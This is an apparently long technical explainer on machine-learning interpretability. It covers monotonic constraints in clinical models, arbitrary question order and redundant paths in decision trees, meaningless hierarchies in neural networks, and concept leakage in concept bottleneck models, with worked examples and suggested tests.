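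2. Tabulate the observed outcome at each level of each constrained input, with the number of patients. This would have exposed the stage pattern in the bladder trial before anyone trained a model.
3. Fit the model with and without the constraints on the same patients, with the same settings and over many folds. Compare the predicted risks of individual patients as well as the AUC.
4. Run the direction test on the unconstrained version. Report how often the risk falls for each input and by how much, and skip altered patients who could not exist.
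5. Look for the cause of each reversal. If it rests on a handful of patients or changes from fold to fold, it is probably noise, and the constraint is likely to help. If it persists across many patients, ask how doctors treated them and whether the records contain an input that would account for it.
6. Average the constrained model's predictions over real patients at each level of the input, to see whether other inputs undo the constraint.
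7. Publish the constrained and unconstrained effects together, and mark every range where the constraint changed the result.

For tumour stage in the bladder model, the note beside the curve could read: "We did not allow the predicted risk to fall with stage. In this cohort, recurrence fell from 45.1% at Ta to 18.8% at Tis, possibly because of treatment. The constraint removed almost all of the effect of stage, so this curve does not show how stage affects recurrence."

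## Checking whether the order of questions in a tree means anything

Unlike an additive model, a decision tree puts its inputs in an order, and people readily assume the first question is the most important. Suppose a hospital moves pneumonia patients to intensive care if they have both low blood oxygen (A) and fast breathing (B), or both low blood pressure (C) and confusion (D). All four signs play equal parts in the rule "(A and B) or (C and D)", but a tree has to put one of them on top. With A on top, the smallest tree has seven paths. A dash marks a question that the path skips.

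| A | B | C | D | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | – | – | intensive care |
| yes | no | yes | yes | intensive care |
| yes | no | yes | no | ward |
| yes | no | no | – | ward |
| no | – | yes | yes | intensive care |
| no | – | yes | no | ward |
| no | – | no | – | ward |

The tree needs the questions about C and D twice, once for patients without A and once for patients with A but not B. The hospital could also put B, C or D on top, and it could swap the order of the repeated pair in either branch. That makes 16 smallest trees, and a given patient goes to the same place under all of them.

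Most algorithms grow a tree greedily. They try every question on all the patients, keep the one that separates them best, and repeat this within each resulting group. A common measure of separation is the drop in Gini impurity, 2*p*(1−*p*), where *p* is the share of a group that goes to intensive care. If half the patients have each sign, independently, then asking about any one of the four lowers the average impurity from 0.49 to 0.42. In a real sample the four results would differ slightly by chance, and the question with the lowest impurity would go at the top. Two hospitals with separate samples would choose the same top question only about a quarter of the time, even if both trees reproduced the rule perfectly. Rudin and colleagues add that greedy methods prune a finished tree but never go back to fix a bad question.

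### Steps that did not produce the answer

The tree sends a patient with A, C and D but not B to intensive care along the second path: low oxygen, normal breathing, low blood pressure, confusion. The tree follows exactly these steps, but C and D are enough for intensive care, whatever the patient's oxygen level and breathing rate. A doctor who read the path as a list of reasons would wrongly include low oxygen, and might think that normal breathing counted in favour of intensive care. In a tree with C on top, the same patient's path has only two steps, C and D.

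Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, define a reason as a set of inputs *X* whose values guarantee the decision:

$$\text{for every }x:\quad \text{if }x_i=v_i\text{ for all }i\in X,\ \text{then }\kappa(x)=\kappa(v)$$

Here *v* is the patient, κ is the tree and *x* is any possible patient. The set must also contain no unnecessary inputs. To find such a set, a program goes along the path and lets one input vary at a time. When A varies, the patient still cannot end up on the ward, so the program drops A, and then B for the same reason. If C or D varies, the patient could end up on the ward, so the program keeps both. This took well under a second per tree on average.

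Unnecessary steps are common. Across the datasets that Izza and colleagues tested, 32.1% of paths from one tree-growing program and 46.9% from another contained at least one unnecessary step. The figure was 55% to 75% in four published trees from methods that search for the best small tree. One of these trees classifies finished games of noughts and crosses. A path in it checks five squares, although an X in both right-hand corners guarantees the same answer whatever the other three contain. A much deeper tree for thyroid disease had a path of length 40 where five or six inputs were enough, though some of that length probably comes from repeated questions about the same input.

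Better algorithms cannot always remove the problem. If a hospital reacts to any one of ten warning signs, every correct tree has a path with nine "no" answers followed by a "yes", even though the "yes" alone is the reason for the reaction. Izza and colleagues conclude that people should not call trees interpretable if "interpretable" means giving short explanations. This seems too harsh, because a program can quickly extract short explanations from a tree, but the hospital should print the extracted reason beside the path.

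The decision about a patient can also have more than one reason. For someone with all four signs, the tree with A on top gives A and B as the reason, and the tree with C on top gives C and D. Both are true. Treating the low oxygen would not change the decision, because C and D would still be enough, but a doctor who saw only the first reason might think it would. A search over all the inputs, including those the path skipped, would find both reasons.

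### Importance scores that depend on the order

*Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees* (McTavish, Boner and colleagues, 2025) shows that the order also distorts Gini importance, a popular way to rank inputs. Gini importance adds up how much each input's questions lower the impurity. The rule treats all four inputs in the table's tree alike, but their shares are 14% for A, which is the top question, 29% for B, 19% for C and 38% for D. Measures that use only the tree's decisions, such as Shapley values, do not have this problem.

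McTavish and colleagues also counted how many near-optimal trees differ only in form. On the COMPAS data, they found an average of 3,913 near-optimal trees with at most three questions per path, after discarding trees with pointless final questions. These trees expressed only 2,135 different decision rules. On three other datasets, between 40% and 61% of the trees were duplicates in this sense.

McTavish and colleagues address this by rewriting each tree as a list of sufficient conditions, whose order doesn't matter. All 16 trees for the hospital's rule become "(A and B) or (C and D)". This form is also more useful when a value is missing. If nobody has measured a patient's oxygen, a nurse using the tree in the table cannot get past the first question, even if the patient has low blood pressure and confusion, which are enough to settle the decision. When they deleted half of all values at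 random, the rewritten trees could classify 2.4 to 3.9 times as many cases as the original paths.

The rewriting can be slow for large trees. *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees* (2025) gives a faster way to check whether two trees always agree. A program checks every pair of paths, one from each tree, that lead to different decisions. If no patient could satisfy both paths in any pair, the trees are equivalent.

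### Trees that change with the data

Regrowing a tree often changes its decisions as well as the order of its questions. *Boosted decision trees* (2022), a review for physicists, warns that a small change in the training sample can produce a drastically different tree. With enough data the different trees perform equally well, so their accuracy doesn't show that the structure has changed.

*Improving Stability in Decision Tree Models* (Bertsimas and Digalakis, 2023) describes a hospital that retrains its tree as records accumulate. The new tree may look nothing like the one its doctors had learned to trust. As with additive models, many different trees predict almost equally well, so data from a few new patients can change which one comes out best. Searching for the best whole tree, instead of growing it greedily, reduces the instability but does not remove it.

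Bertsimas and Digalakis measure the distance between two trees by matching up their paths and comparing the ranges of values that each path covers. They selected trees for stability as well as accuracy, which improved stability by 38% on average in six medical problems but reduced predictive power by 4.6%. Their measure ignores the order of questions within a path, but it still exaggerates some differences. Two trees for "A and B" that start with different questions make the same decisions, but the distance between them is not zero because one has the path "no A" and the other has "no B". Some of the measured instability may therefore be harmless reordering.

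### Hierarchies inside neural networks

Designers also impose trees on neural networks, usually by arranging the possible answers in a hierarchy. To recognise a cat, the network first chooses between animals and vehicles, then between kinds of animal. The probability of "cat" is the product of the probabilities along its path:

$$p(\text{cat})=p(\text{animal})\times p(\text{domesticated}\mid\text{animal})\times p(\text{cat}\mid\text{domesticated})$$

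The labels on the inner nodes need not describe what the network does there. *A Survey of Neural Trees* (2022) notes that an inner node may stand for a group of classes with no meaning of its own. In *Concept Flow Models*, Wang and Paschke (2026) build their hierarchy by averaging a pretrained network's representations of the images in each class and repeatedly merging the most similar classes. A language model then names each inner node from the list of classes below it. The name therefore summarises that list and may have little to do with the features the network uses to choose a branch.

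One of the paper's examples shows the risk. The model correctly identifies a belted kingfisher through a node labeled "Songbirds & Passerines", but kingfishers are neither. The explanation also lists "orange streaks", which the bird in the photograph does not have.

Wang and Paschke tested whether the hierarchy matters by replacing it with a random one. Accuracy fell from 92.3% to 90.8% on ten everyday classes and from 65.8% to 60.4% on 200 bird species. Across five datasets, the loss ranged from 1.4 to almost 11 percentage points. Grouping similar classes seems to help, but high accuracy is weak evidence that a hierarchy makes sense, because the model that grouped the ten everyday classes at random was still right about 90% of the time.

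*Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests something closer to meaning. If a model detects a school in an image, it should also detect a building. The test counts how often the specific concept is active without the general one:

$$\text{Consistency}=1-\frac{\text{cases with the specific concept but not the general one}}{\text{cases with the specific concept}}$$

A model could score 100% by activating every concept, so models are compared with the same number of active concepts. When that number was limited most tightly, a model with hierarchy built into its geometry was more than twice as consistent as an ordinary one. A low score proves that something is wrong with the labels, but they can still be wrong when the score is high, since "school" and "building" could both respond to brick walls.

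### Sentences composed along a tree

The clearest evidence on imposed trees comes from language. Linguists describe a sentence as a tree of phrases, and the tree can determine what the sentence means. In "I saw the man with the telescope", the man has the telescope if "the man with the telescope" is one phrase; otherwise, the speaker has it. Some neural networks of the 2010s followed such trees, combining words into phrases and phrases into a sentence. A few learned their own trees while training on another task and did better than networks that used grammatical trees, but this alone doesn't show that they had discovered a better grammar.

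Williams, Drozdov and Bowman tested this with two such networks, ST-Gumbel and RL-SPINN, in *Do latent tree learning models identify meaningful structure in sentences?* (2017). The networks had to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The table gives their accuracy, the overlap of their trees with those that linguists drew for newspaper text, and the overlap between trees from separate training runs. An overlap of 100 means the trees are identical.

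| Source of the trees | Accuracy | Overlap with grammar | Overlap between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on grammatical trees | 68.1% | 54.3 | 73.2 |
| Learned by ST-Gumbel | 69.5% | 19.0 | 49.9 |
| Learned by RL-SPINN | 67.3% | 13.2 | 92.7 |
| Random | 68.0% | 21.3 | 32.6 |
| No tree | 69.1% | – | – |

The most accurate network produced trees that matched grammar no better than random trees did. ST-Gumbel joined the first two words of a sentence in 77.4% of cases, whatever they were, and produced "phrases" such as "we briefly" and "discussed the". Trees can also be the same in every run and be meaningless. RL-SPINN's trees were highly consistent only because it had learned to add words one at a time from left to right.

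The trees mattered so little partly because another network had already processed each sentence and given every word some information about its neighbours, much as in the attention models. Without that step, random trees fell to 66.2% while trees from a grammatical parser reached 67.6%, so grammar helped a little when the network had to rely on the tree.

Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *On Tree-Based Neural Sentence Modeling*, extended the comparison to ten tasks, including translation and sorting news by topic. They replaced grammatical trees with trivial ones that repeatedly split the sentence in half or added words one by one from either end. The trivial trees did about as well or better on all ten tasks. For reproducing a sentence word by word, trees that put the first words nearest the top scored 80.4, against 72.9 for grammatical trees. Shi and colleagues suggest this is because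 the output starts with those words, and an error there makes the rest worse. Trees that split sentences in half may do well because they keep every word close to the top. In a sentence of 32 words, each word goes through five combinations, compared with up to 31 when the network adds words one by one.

These results show that a network can benefit from a tree for reasons unrelated to what the tree appears to represent, but they do not show that sentences lack structure.

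### When a tree is a good choice

Trees suit data with many categories and complicated interactions, which additive models handle badly. Small trees can also be accurate if an algorithm optimises the whole tree at once. In an example from Rudin and colleagues using Monk 2, a standard artificial dataset, a greedy algorithm's tree had 16 final groups and classified 69.4% of new cases correctly, while an optimal tree had nine groups and classified 73.2% correctly. They report that fully optimised trees match neural networks and large collections of trees on many problems, and Bertsimas and Digalakis say such trees often compete with the best black boxes. As of 2021, however, optimising a whole tree took minutes for a few thousand records with tens of yes-or-no inputs, and larger datasets remained difficult.

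The order of questions can be arbitrary even in a more accurate tree. The true rule in Monk 2 is that exactly two of six attributes take their first value. This rule treats all six attributes alike, so the order in the optimal tree is as arbitrary as in the greedy one.

Some orders mean something. A question about the week of pregnancy makes sense only after a question about whether the patient is pregnant, and biologists have independent evidence that animal species form a hierarchy. The order can also be a practical choice. McTavish and colleagues assigned a cost to each input and found cheaper orders for collecting the values without changing any decision. A hospital has good reason to put a quick question before an expensive scan, but that order is not a ranking of causes.

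### Testing a tree before relying on it

For an ordinary decision tree, the hospital can draw a hundred or so resampled training sets, regrow the tree on each and record which question comes first. *Knowledge Distillation Decision Tree for Unravelling Black-box Machine Learning Models* (2022) suggests recording how often the algorithm chooses each input and how much the cut-off for a given input varies. The hospital should then rewrite the trees as sufficient conditions and compare those. If the top question changes but the conditions stay the same, the order is arbitrary and the rule is reliable. If the conditions change too, a doctor should not treat any one tree's rule as a finding about patients. Even if the top question of a greedy tree never changes, this shows only that it separates the patients better than any other single question.

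RL-SPINN's consistent trees show that resampling is not enough to test a hierarchy inside a neural network. The designer should also shuffle the classes among the tree's leaves, retrain the network several times and compare the accuracy. For sentences, the comparison should include both trivial and random trees. If the alternative hierarchies give equal accuracy, the network's accuracy doesn't support the original one.

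The node labels should be tested separately. *NBDT* (2020), which introduced a method for turning image classifiers into trees, proposes a test with four steps: state what a node is supposed to separate, collect images of classes the network wasn't trained on, run them through the node, and count how many take the expected branch. If a node is labeled "animal or vehicle", an elephant should take the animal branch. This label passed the test on a network trained on ten classes. But the paper warns that a node may respond to the setting instead, such as land or water, so an elephant photographed on grass could take the animal branch because of the grass. The new images should therefore include animals on roads and vehicles in fields.

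## Measuring what a concept score carries beyond its name

Wang and Paschke built their hierarchy before naming its nodes. In a concept bottleneck model, people choose the names first and label the training images with them before training the network. Researchers built models like this as early as 2009, and Koh and colleagues gave them their current name and form in 2020.

The model first uses an encoder φ to score an X-ray *x* for concepts such as fluid around the lungs, then uses a label predictor ψ to compute the answer *y* from those scores. The label predictor is often a weighted sum, so a doctor can see how much each concept contributed. Below, *c* is the true label of a concept, 1 for present and 0 for absent.

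Koh and colleagues described three ways to train the two parts.

- Independent training fits the encoder to the true concept labels, and fits the label predictor to those same labels. Neither part sees the other until training is over.
- Sequential training fits the encoder in the same way, but then fits the label predictor to the encoder's scores.
- Joint training fits both parts at once by minimising

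$$\lambda\,L_c(\phi(x),c)+L_y(\psi(\phi(x)),y)$$

Here *L_c* measures the errors in the concepts, *L_y* measures the errors in the answer, and λ sets how much the concept errors count. When λ is zero, training does nothing to make the scores match their names, and the model is an ordinary black box.

Designs also differ in what the label predictor receives. A hard model rounds each score to yes or no, while a soft model passes on the probability. A logit model passes on the unbounded number from which the network would compute that probability.

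### Sufficient but not minimal

All these methods reward the encoder for a score that identifies its concept. None of them penalises a score for containing something else as well. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, state this with mutual information, *I*(*A*;*B*), which is the number of bits that knowing *A* removes from the uncertainty about *B*. Training pushes *I*(*Z*;*C*) up, where *Z* is the score and *C* the concept, so that the score becomes sufficient: it contains everything there is to know about the concept. A minimal score would contain only that, which requires

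$$I(Z;X\mid C)=0$$

If the fluid score carried only what its name says, someone who already knew whether the patient had fluid would learn nothing more about the X-ray from it. The ordinary training objective has no term that enforces this. Almudévar and colleagues point out that, in the worst case, the part of the network assigned to a concept could encode the whole image and still meet that objective.

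They show that training permits leakage, but not how much occurs. Leakage can also occur without an incentive. Suppose staff X-ray the sickest patients in bed with a portable machine that takes blurrier pictures. Fluid is harder to detect in a blurry picture, so a well-trained encoder gives it a score of 0.7 instead of the 0.9 it would give with a sharp picture. Both scores may be correct as probabilities, but the 0.7 is also a sign that the patient was too ill to get up.

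### Four scores that give away the answer

As a simple numerical example, suppose the hospital uses the model to find rib fractures. Half the patients in its data have fluid around the lungs, half have a fracture, and the two are unrelated. The encoder produces only four values for fluid.

| Fluid | Fracture | Share of patients | Fluid score | Score rounded at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 25% | 0.1 | No |
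| No | Yes | 25% | 0.3 | No |
| Yes | No | 25% | 0.7 | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | 25% | 0.9 | Yes |

Rounding gives the right answer about fluid for every patient, so the model's concept accuracy is 100%. But each score also shows whether the patient has a rib fracture. *I*(*Z*;*X*|*C*) is 1 bit, because among patients with fluid the score can still take two equally likely values, and the image determines which. A doctor who sees "fluid: 0.9" will read it as strong evidence of fluid and won't suspect that it also carries information about the ribs.

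Joint training can favour these scores. The usual concept loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives the correct label. Scores of exactly 0 and 1 would make this loss zero, but if no other concept helps, the label predictor could only guess about fractures, and the label loss would be about 0.69. With the four scores, the concept loss is about 0.23 and the label loss can fall almost to zero, so the leaking scores have the lower total loss whenever λ is below about 3. Raising λ makes the leak harder to see before it removes it. With scores of 0.01, 0.03, 0.97 and 0.99, the leaking version still has the lower total until λ reaches about 34.

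A label predictor that is a weighted sum cannot identify patients with fractures from the fluid score alone, because they score 0.3 or 0.9 while other patients score 0.1 or 0.7. It can if the concept list also contains a near-synonym. Suppose "pleural effusion", the medical term for the same fluid, has a score of 0.1 or 0.7 that is unaffected by fractures. Subtracting it from the fluid score leaves 0.2 for patients with a fracture and 0 for everyone else.

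Two papers drew attention to this problem in 2021, *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* by Margeloiu and colleagues and *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* by Mahinpei and colleagues. Later work credits both with finding that soft scores can encode information about the answer beyond whether the concept is present. Researchers have since described a separate fault, non-locality, where a concept's score responds to the wrong part of the image.

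### Two measures of leakage

The most developed measures come from Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2026), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*. Concept-task leakage is the extra information that a score has about the answer, compared with the true label of the same concept:

$$\text{CTL}=\frac{I(Z;Y)-I(C;Y)}{H(Y)}$$

*Y* is the answer and *H*(*Y*) is its entropy, the number of bits someone would need to remove all uncertainty about it. A negative result counts as zero. In the fracture example the entropy is 1 bit. The true fluid label gives 0 bits about fractures and the score gives 1, so

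$$\text{CTL}=\frac{1-0}{1}=1$$

which is the highest possible value.

Inter-concept leakage is the extra information that two scores have about each other. The measure first puts the information that any two quantities share on a scale from 0 to 1:

$$S(A,B)=\frac{I(A;B)}{\sqrt{H(A)\,H(B)}}$$

The leakage between two concepts is then $S(Z_1,Z_2)-S(C_1,C_2)$, the value for their scores minus the value for their true labels. Negative results again count as zero.

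Parisini and colleagues give the example of a tumour's grade, which is how aggressive it looks under a microscope, and its stage, which is how far the cancer has spread. Doctors define and use the two separately, but they correlate, so a grade score may come to include information about stage.

The two kinds of leakage can come from the same source. Suppose another concept, unrelated to fluid, also has four scores that encode the fracture in the same way. Each concept's score then has an entropy of 2 bits and the pair share 1 bit, so their inter-concept leakage is 0.5. This may partly explain a result in *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues, 2026). In a jointly trained model that sorted illustrated news articles by topic, the concepts that leaked most about the topic also tended to leak most about each other. The concepts that the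 model detected worst leaked more about the topic than the rest. The model was right 98.1% of the time, against 98.5% for the same kind of network without concepts. The paper's formula for inter-concept leakage divides by slightly different entropies, so its values are not comparable with those of Parisini and colleagues.

Accuracy alone can fail to reveal leakage. Parisini and colleagues trained two soft models on computer-generated pictures of coloured solids, one with λ = 0.1 and one with λ = 0.01. Both identified every concept and every answer correctly. When the label predictors received the true concept labels instead of the scores, the λ = 0.1 model still answered every case correctly, but the λ = 0.01 model's accuracy fell by about 67 percentage points. Both leakage measures distinguished the two models. Across six synthetic datasets, the correlation between concept-task leakage and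 this drop in accuracy ranged from 0.54 to 0.84, though the lowest value could be due to chance (p = 0.059). Independently trained hard models scored close to zero, as expected. An older measure, the oracle impurity score, gave these hard models values as high as those of models that leaked.

Real scores are continuous, so a table of four values is not enough to calculate these quantities. Parisini and colleagues estimate them from the distances between neighbouring data points. The estimates become biased when a concept is represented by many numbers instead of one.

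### What makes a model leak

The same experiments suggest several causes of leakage, the most obvious being a low λ. Leakage fell as λ rose but levelled off above zero, and the models often failed to learn the task when λ exceeded about 10. Logit models leaked more than soft ones, presumably because an unbounded number can carry more extra information than a probability.

An incomplete list of concepts also increases leakage. When Parisini and colleagues removed about a third of the concepts, leakage rose in eight of nine comparisons. The missing information was still useful for the answer, and the model could pass it on only through the remaining scores.

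A label predictor that is too simple has a similar effect. In one test, the answer depended on combinations of concepts, which a weighted sum cannot represent. A weighted sum of the true concepts was right 85.9% of the time and a hard model 85.4%, but a soft model with the same kind of label predictor reached 99.8%. The extra 14 points must have come from something in the scores other than the concepts. An additive model misdescribes interactions because it cannot represent them, but a concept bottleneck model's opaque encoder can work them into the scores before they are summed. The weights are still easy to read, but they apply to scores that no longer match their names.

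Concept embedding models give each concept a list of numbers, 16 in these experiments, which the label predictor uses in place of a single score. Training with a higher λ made each list more informative about its own concept, but also about the other concepts. In their 2025 preprint, Parisini and colleagues concluded that such models are not interpretable. The published abstract is more restrained and describes them as a case study, with concept-task leakage "present by design".

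### Training on shuffled labels and random concepts

Another way to test whether the names matter is to train on labels that don't describe the images. In *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, Park (November 2026) gave every training image the concept labels of another image chosen at random, then retrained each model with the same settings. The reassigned labels keep their frequencies and usual combinations. If a model's answers depend on what its concepts mean, it should now do no better than guessing.

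On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, Park's own model and a hard model both scored 1.0%, the same as guessing. A model that treats the concept scores as correlated random quantities scored 5.0%. A label-free concept bottleneck model scored 65.3%, about the same as with the correct labels (64.8%).

The label-free model doesn't need human labels. A language model writes the list of concepts, and CLIP, a network that measures how well a picture matches a piece of text, scores the image against each concept. To run the test, Park had to switch off a filter that removes badly learned concepts, because it would have removed all of them. The 65.3% therefore shows that the design can classify images without meaningful concepts, but not how much a normally trained copy relies on that ability.

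The hard model's good result also needs careful interpretation, because rounding alone does not prevent leakage. Seven yes/no concepts have 128 combinations, enough to give each of the 100 classes its own code, and this model had 892 concepts. Parisini and colleagues reserve the word "hard" for models whose parts are trained independently, so that training does not reward the encoder for learning such a code. Park's hard model was trained partly on the answers, which does reward it. Presumably the concept loss was strong enough to prevent a code from forming, and a smaller weight on that loss might have changed the result.

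Label-free models are a type of post-hoc concept bottleneck, which freezes a trained network and adds a concept layer and a new label predictor on top. Unlike a post-hoc explanation in the usual sense, the concept layer is part of the computation that produces the answer. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, replaced the concepts in such models with random mixtures of the frozen network's internal values. On CIFAR-100, accuracy rose with the number of mixtures, and models with real concepts were only marginally more accurate than models with the same number of random mixtures.

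The reason is mostly algebra. If a network had two internal values, *a*₁ and *a*₂, then two random mixtures such as 0.5*a*₁ − 1.2*a*₂ and 0.9*a*₁ + 0.4*a*₂ would be two equations in two unknowns, and a label predictor could solve them. Real networks have hundreds of internal values, but these tend to vary in far fewer independent directions. Schmalwasser and colleagues write the values as *a* = *Uz*, where *z* has only *m* numbers, and the random scores as *s* = σ(*Pa*), where *P* is a random matrix and σ an invertible function. With at least *m* scores,

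$$a=U(PU)^{\dagger}\sigma^{-1}(s)$$

recovers the original values exactly († marks a generalised inverse). The label predictor can then do whatever the original network did. A long list of concepts can thus give high accuracy whatever the concepts are called.

### What the leakage measures miss

A leakage measure describes the concept scores, but the system's answer may not depend on those scores. In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark from pictures of fictional robots, in which a known rule determines each robot's type from its body parts. They measured leakage in one training run of each of four designs.

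| Design | Concept-task leakage | Inter-concept leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Standard concept bottleneck | 0.052 | 0.012 |
| Concept embedding | 0.098 | 0.024 |
| Probabilistic | 0.108 | 0.041 |
| Energy-based | 0.002 | 0.000 |

Until someone corrects a concept, the energy-based model predicts the robot's type directly from the picture, so its concept scores play no part in the answer, even though the model looks almost perfect. When Skirzyński and colleagues retrained it without any concept learning, its accuracy rose by about 8 percentage points. The original model's explanation fails nativeness, one of Guide Labs' five conditions, because it names parts that did not produce the output.

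The standard model's encoder, by contrast, was trained only on concept labels and was not given the robots' types. Its scores still carried some extra information about the types, as one would expect from Almudévar and colleagues' argument, but that information had no effect on the predictions. When Skirzyński and colleagues fed the model its own scores rounded to yes or no, its accuracy did not change, probably because its label predictor already worked with yes/no values.

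This rounding test is an easy way to check whether a model uses leaked information. In the fracture example, it would cut accuracy from 100% to 50%. In a label-free model of the robots, with concept labels from CLIP, rounding cut accuracy by 11.3 points on the robots that the test selected. Replacing the scores with the correct concept labels cut it by 14.7 points, so most of the loss in both cases came from discarding the exact scores.

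Some leaks escape both measures because concept-task leakage counts only information about the answer, and inter-concept leakage counts only information about other concepts on the list. If the fluid score also encoded the patient's gender, and gender were neither on the list nor related to fractures, both measures would be zero. They can also miss information spread over several scores. Suppose each of two scores also encodes one random yes/no value, and patients have a fracture exactly when the two values differ. The two scores together reveal whether a patient has a fracture, but both measures are again zero because neither score alone contains information about fractures and the scores are unrelated to each other.

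Poor detection can also hide a leak. A score that misses many cases of its concept loses some of the true label's information about the answer. If the score gains an equal amount of information about the answer from other sources, the difference in the formula is zero.

### Wrong concepts without leakage

A fluid score that is always "absent" contains no information, so it cannot leak, but it is wrong for every patient with fluid. In the portable X-ray machine example, the scores leak even though they are correct as probabilities. Schmalwasser and colleagues also note that a concept layer can be unfaithful without leaking, and can leak while being faithful. They call a layer faithful if it has the smallest possible expected error against the true concepts, on the kind of images the model will be used on.

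Schmalwasser and colleagues tested this on synthetic pictures of simple objects in 36 classes, where the shape, color and texture of every object are known. They trained each concept layer on a different source of labels. For each layer, they compared two label predictors, one trained on the layer's scores and the other a fixed ideal rule that maps the true concepts to the correct class. The ideal rule works only if each score measures the concept it is named after.

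| Source of the concept labels | Concept accuracy | Class accuracy, trained predictor | Class accuracy, ideal rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels, same kind of pictures | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Correct labels, very different pictures | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| Correct labels with 25% random errors | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| DINOv3, an image network | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| Grounding DINO, an object detector | 85% | 100% | 4% |

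Guessing would be right about 3% of the time. The trained predictor solved the task almost perfectly in every row, so nobody could have told the good concept layers from the bad ones by class accuracy. Many of the bad layers probably leaked as well, because a trained predictor can reach 100% only if the scores identify the class in some way.

The third row shows that wrong labels need not do much harm. During training, the push that wrong labels give to the concept layer is proportional to

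$$E\big[(\tilde c(x)-c^*(x))\otimes f(x)\big]$$

where *c̃* is the label used in training, *c\** the true label, and *f*(*x*) the frozen network's internal values. If the errors have nothing to do with the picture, they average out. If a labelling program reports a boat whenever it detects water, they don't, and the "boat" score becomes partly a score for water.

Grounding DINO's result shows that high concept accuracy can be misleading. The detector often missed concepts that were present, probably because it had learned from natural photographs. When each concept is absent from most pictures, a detector that nearly always marks concepts absent can still be right 85% of the time. The correlation between label errors and internal values would not have exposed the problem either. It was slightly lower on average for Grounding DINO (0.142) than for CLIP (0.152) and DINOv3 (0.155), so Grounding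 DINO ranks best by Schmalwasser and colleagues' criterion, even though its concepts worked worst with the ideal rule. The criterion also needs to account for the size of the errors.

One proposed check for concept layers that learned from other pictures needs no concept labels for the new task. A tester trains a simple classifier to distinguish the original pictures from the new task's pictures using the network's internal values. The more easily the classifier succeeds, the less the concepts are likely to transfer. In the reported experiments, this measure correlated above 0.9 with the actual loss of concept accuracy.

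### The order of the tests

Some of these tests mean little until the model has passed others, and they differ greatly in cost. A hospital could run them in this order.

1. Check that the answer depends on the scores. Keep each patient's X-ray, swap in another patient's concept scores, and see whether the predictions follow the new scores. If they don't, the scores are not an explanation of the answer and there is no point in measuring their leakage.
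2. Compare the scores with radiologists' labels on the hospital's own X-rays. Report the accuracy separately for patients who have each concept and patients who don't, so that a score stuck at "absent" cannot pass.
3. Train the same kind of label predictor on the true concept labels, followed by a more flexible one. If only the flexible one does well, the original predictor is too simple. If neither does, the list of concepts is probably incomplete. A full model that clearly beats the predictor it contains, when that predictor has the true labels, is likely to be using leaked information.
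4. Round the scores to yes or no and run the model again. A large drop is a reason for suspicion, though part of it may come from losing legitimate uncertainty about the concepts.
5. Compute both leakage measures for every concept, over several training runs. Include an independently trained hard model on the same data, whose values show how far from zero the estimates stray by chance.
6. Look for particular information that would matter if it leaked, such as gender or the type of X-ray machine. Among patients with the same true label for a concept, train a small classifier to predict gender from that concept's score. If it does better than guessing on new patients, the score contains more than its name.
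7. Shuffle the concept labels and retrain. This comes last because it requires a new model, and because it tests what the design is capable of, while the earlier steps test the model that the hospital would actually use.

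## Deciding whether to remove leaked information or keep it

A hospital whose concept scores contain leaked information can try to remove it, or keep it and control how the model uses it. The choice matters most when doctors correct the scores. Such a correction, called an intervention, replaces a concept score with a chosen value, and the label predictor then computes a new answer. For example, if the model misses fluid on an X-ray, a doctor can set the fluid score to 1. Doctors can also intervene to give the model a hint, such as that a patient is known to have bone spurs.

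Overwriting a score also erases any other information it encodes. In the earlier four-score example, the model reports a fracture when the fluid score is more than 0.1 above the score for "pleural effusion". For a patient with fluid and no fracture, both scores are 0.7. If a doctor confirms the fluid by setting its score to 1, the difference rises to 0.3 and the model wrongly reports a fracture. If doctors set the fluid score to its true value for every patient, the model's accuracy would fall from 100% to 50%.

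The same thing happens in trained models. In *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, setting all the concepts to their true values raised a hard model's accuracy but sharply lowered a label-free model's. Almudévar and colleagues found that an ordinary concept bottleneck model could make more errors as testers corrected more of its concepts. On a set of animal photographs where all the designs leaked little, corrections worked about equally well for every design.

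When scores are unbounded, it is unclear what value a doctor should enter. Developers usually use the 95th percentile of the training scores for "present" and the 5th for "absent". Almudévar and colleagues object that no single value can represent "fluid present" if the score depends on more than its concept.

### Three ways to remove it

The simplest remedy is to pass on only a yes or no for each concept, not an exact score. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested this on artificial data whose concepts contained no information about the answer. A model that passed on exact scores was still highly accurate, which must have been due to leakage. Passing on only yes or no lowered its accuracy to about 50%, as expected with uninformative concepts.

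Rounding also discards legitimate uncertainty, such as whether a faint shadow is fluid. The same paper recovered some of that uncertainty on data with ambiguous concepts by repeating the yes/no prediction many times with small random changes to the network. Yes/no scores don't block every leak either, because irrelevant concepts can still carry unintended information, as *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) also notes.

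Independent training prevents the label predictor from learning to rely on leaked information, because it is trained only on true concept labels. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) distinguishes this from a hard model because the independently trained predictor receives probabilities after training instead of yes/no values. Extra information in those probabilities can still change the predicted label, but only by accident.

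The third remedy acts on the encoder. Almudévar and colleagues call their design a Minimal Concept Bottleneck Model, and train it to minimise

$$L_y+\beta\sum_j L_{c,j}+\gamma\sum_j\big(z_j-g(c_j)\big)^2$$

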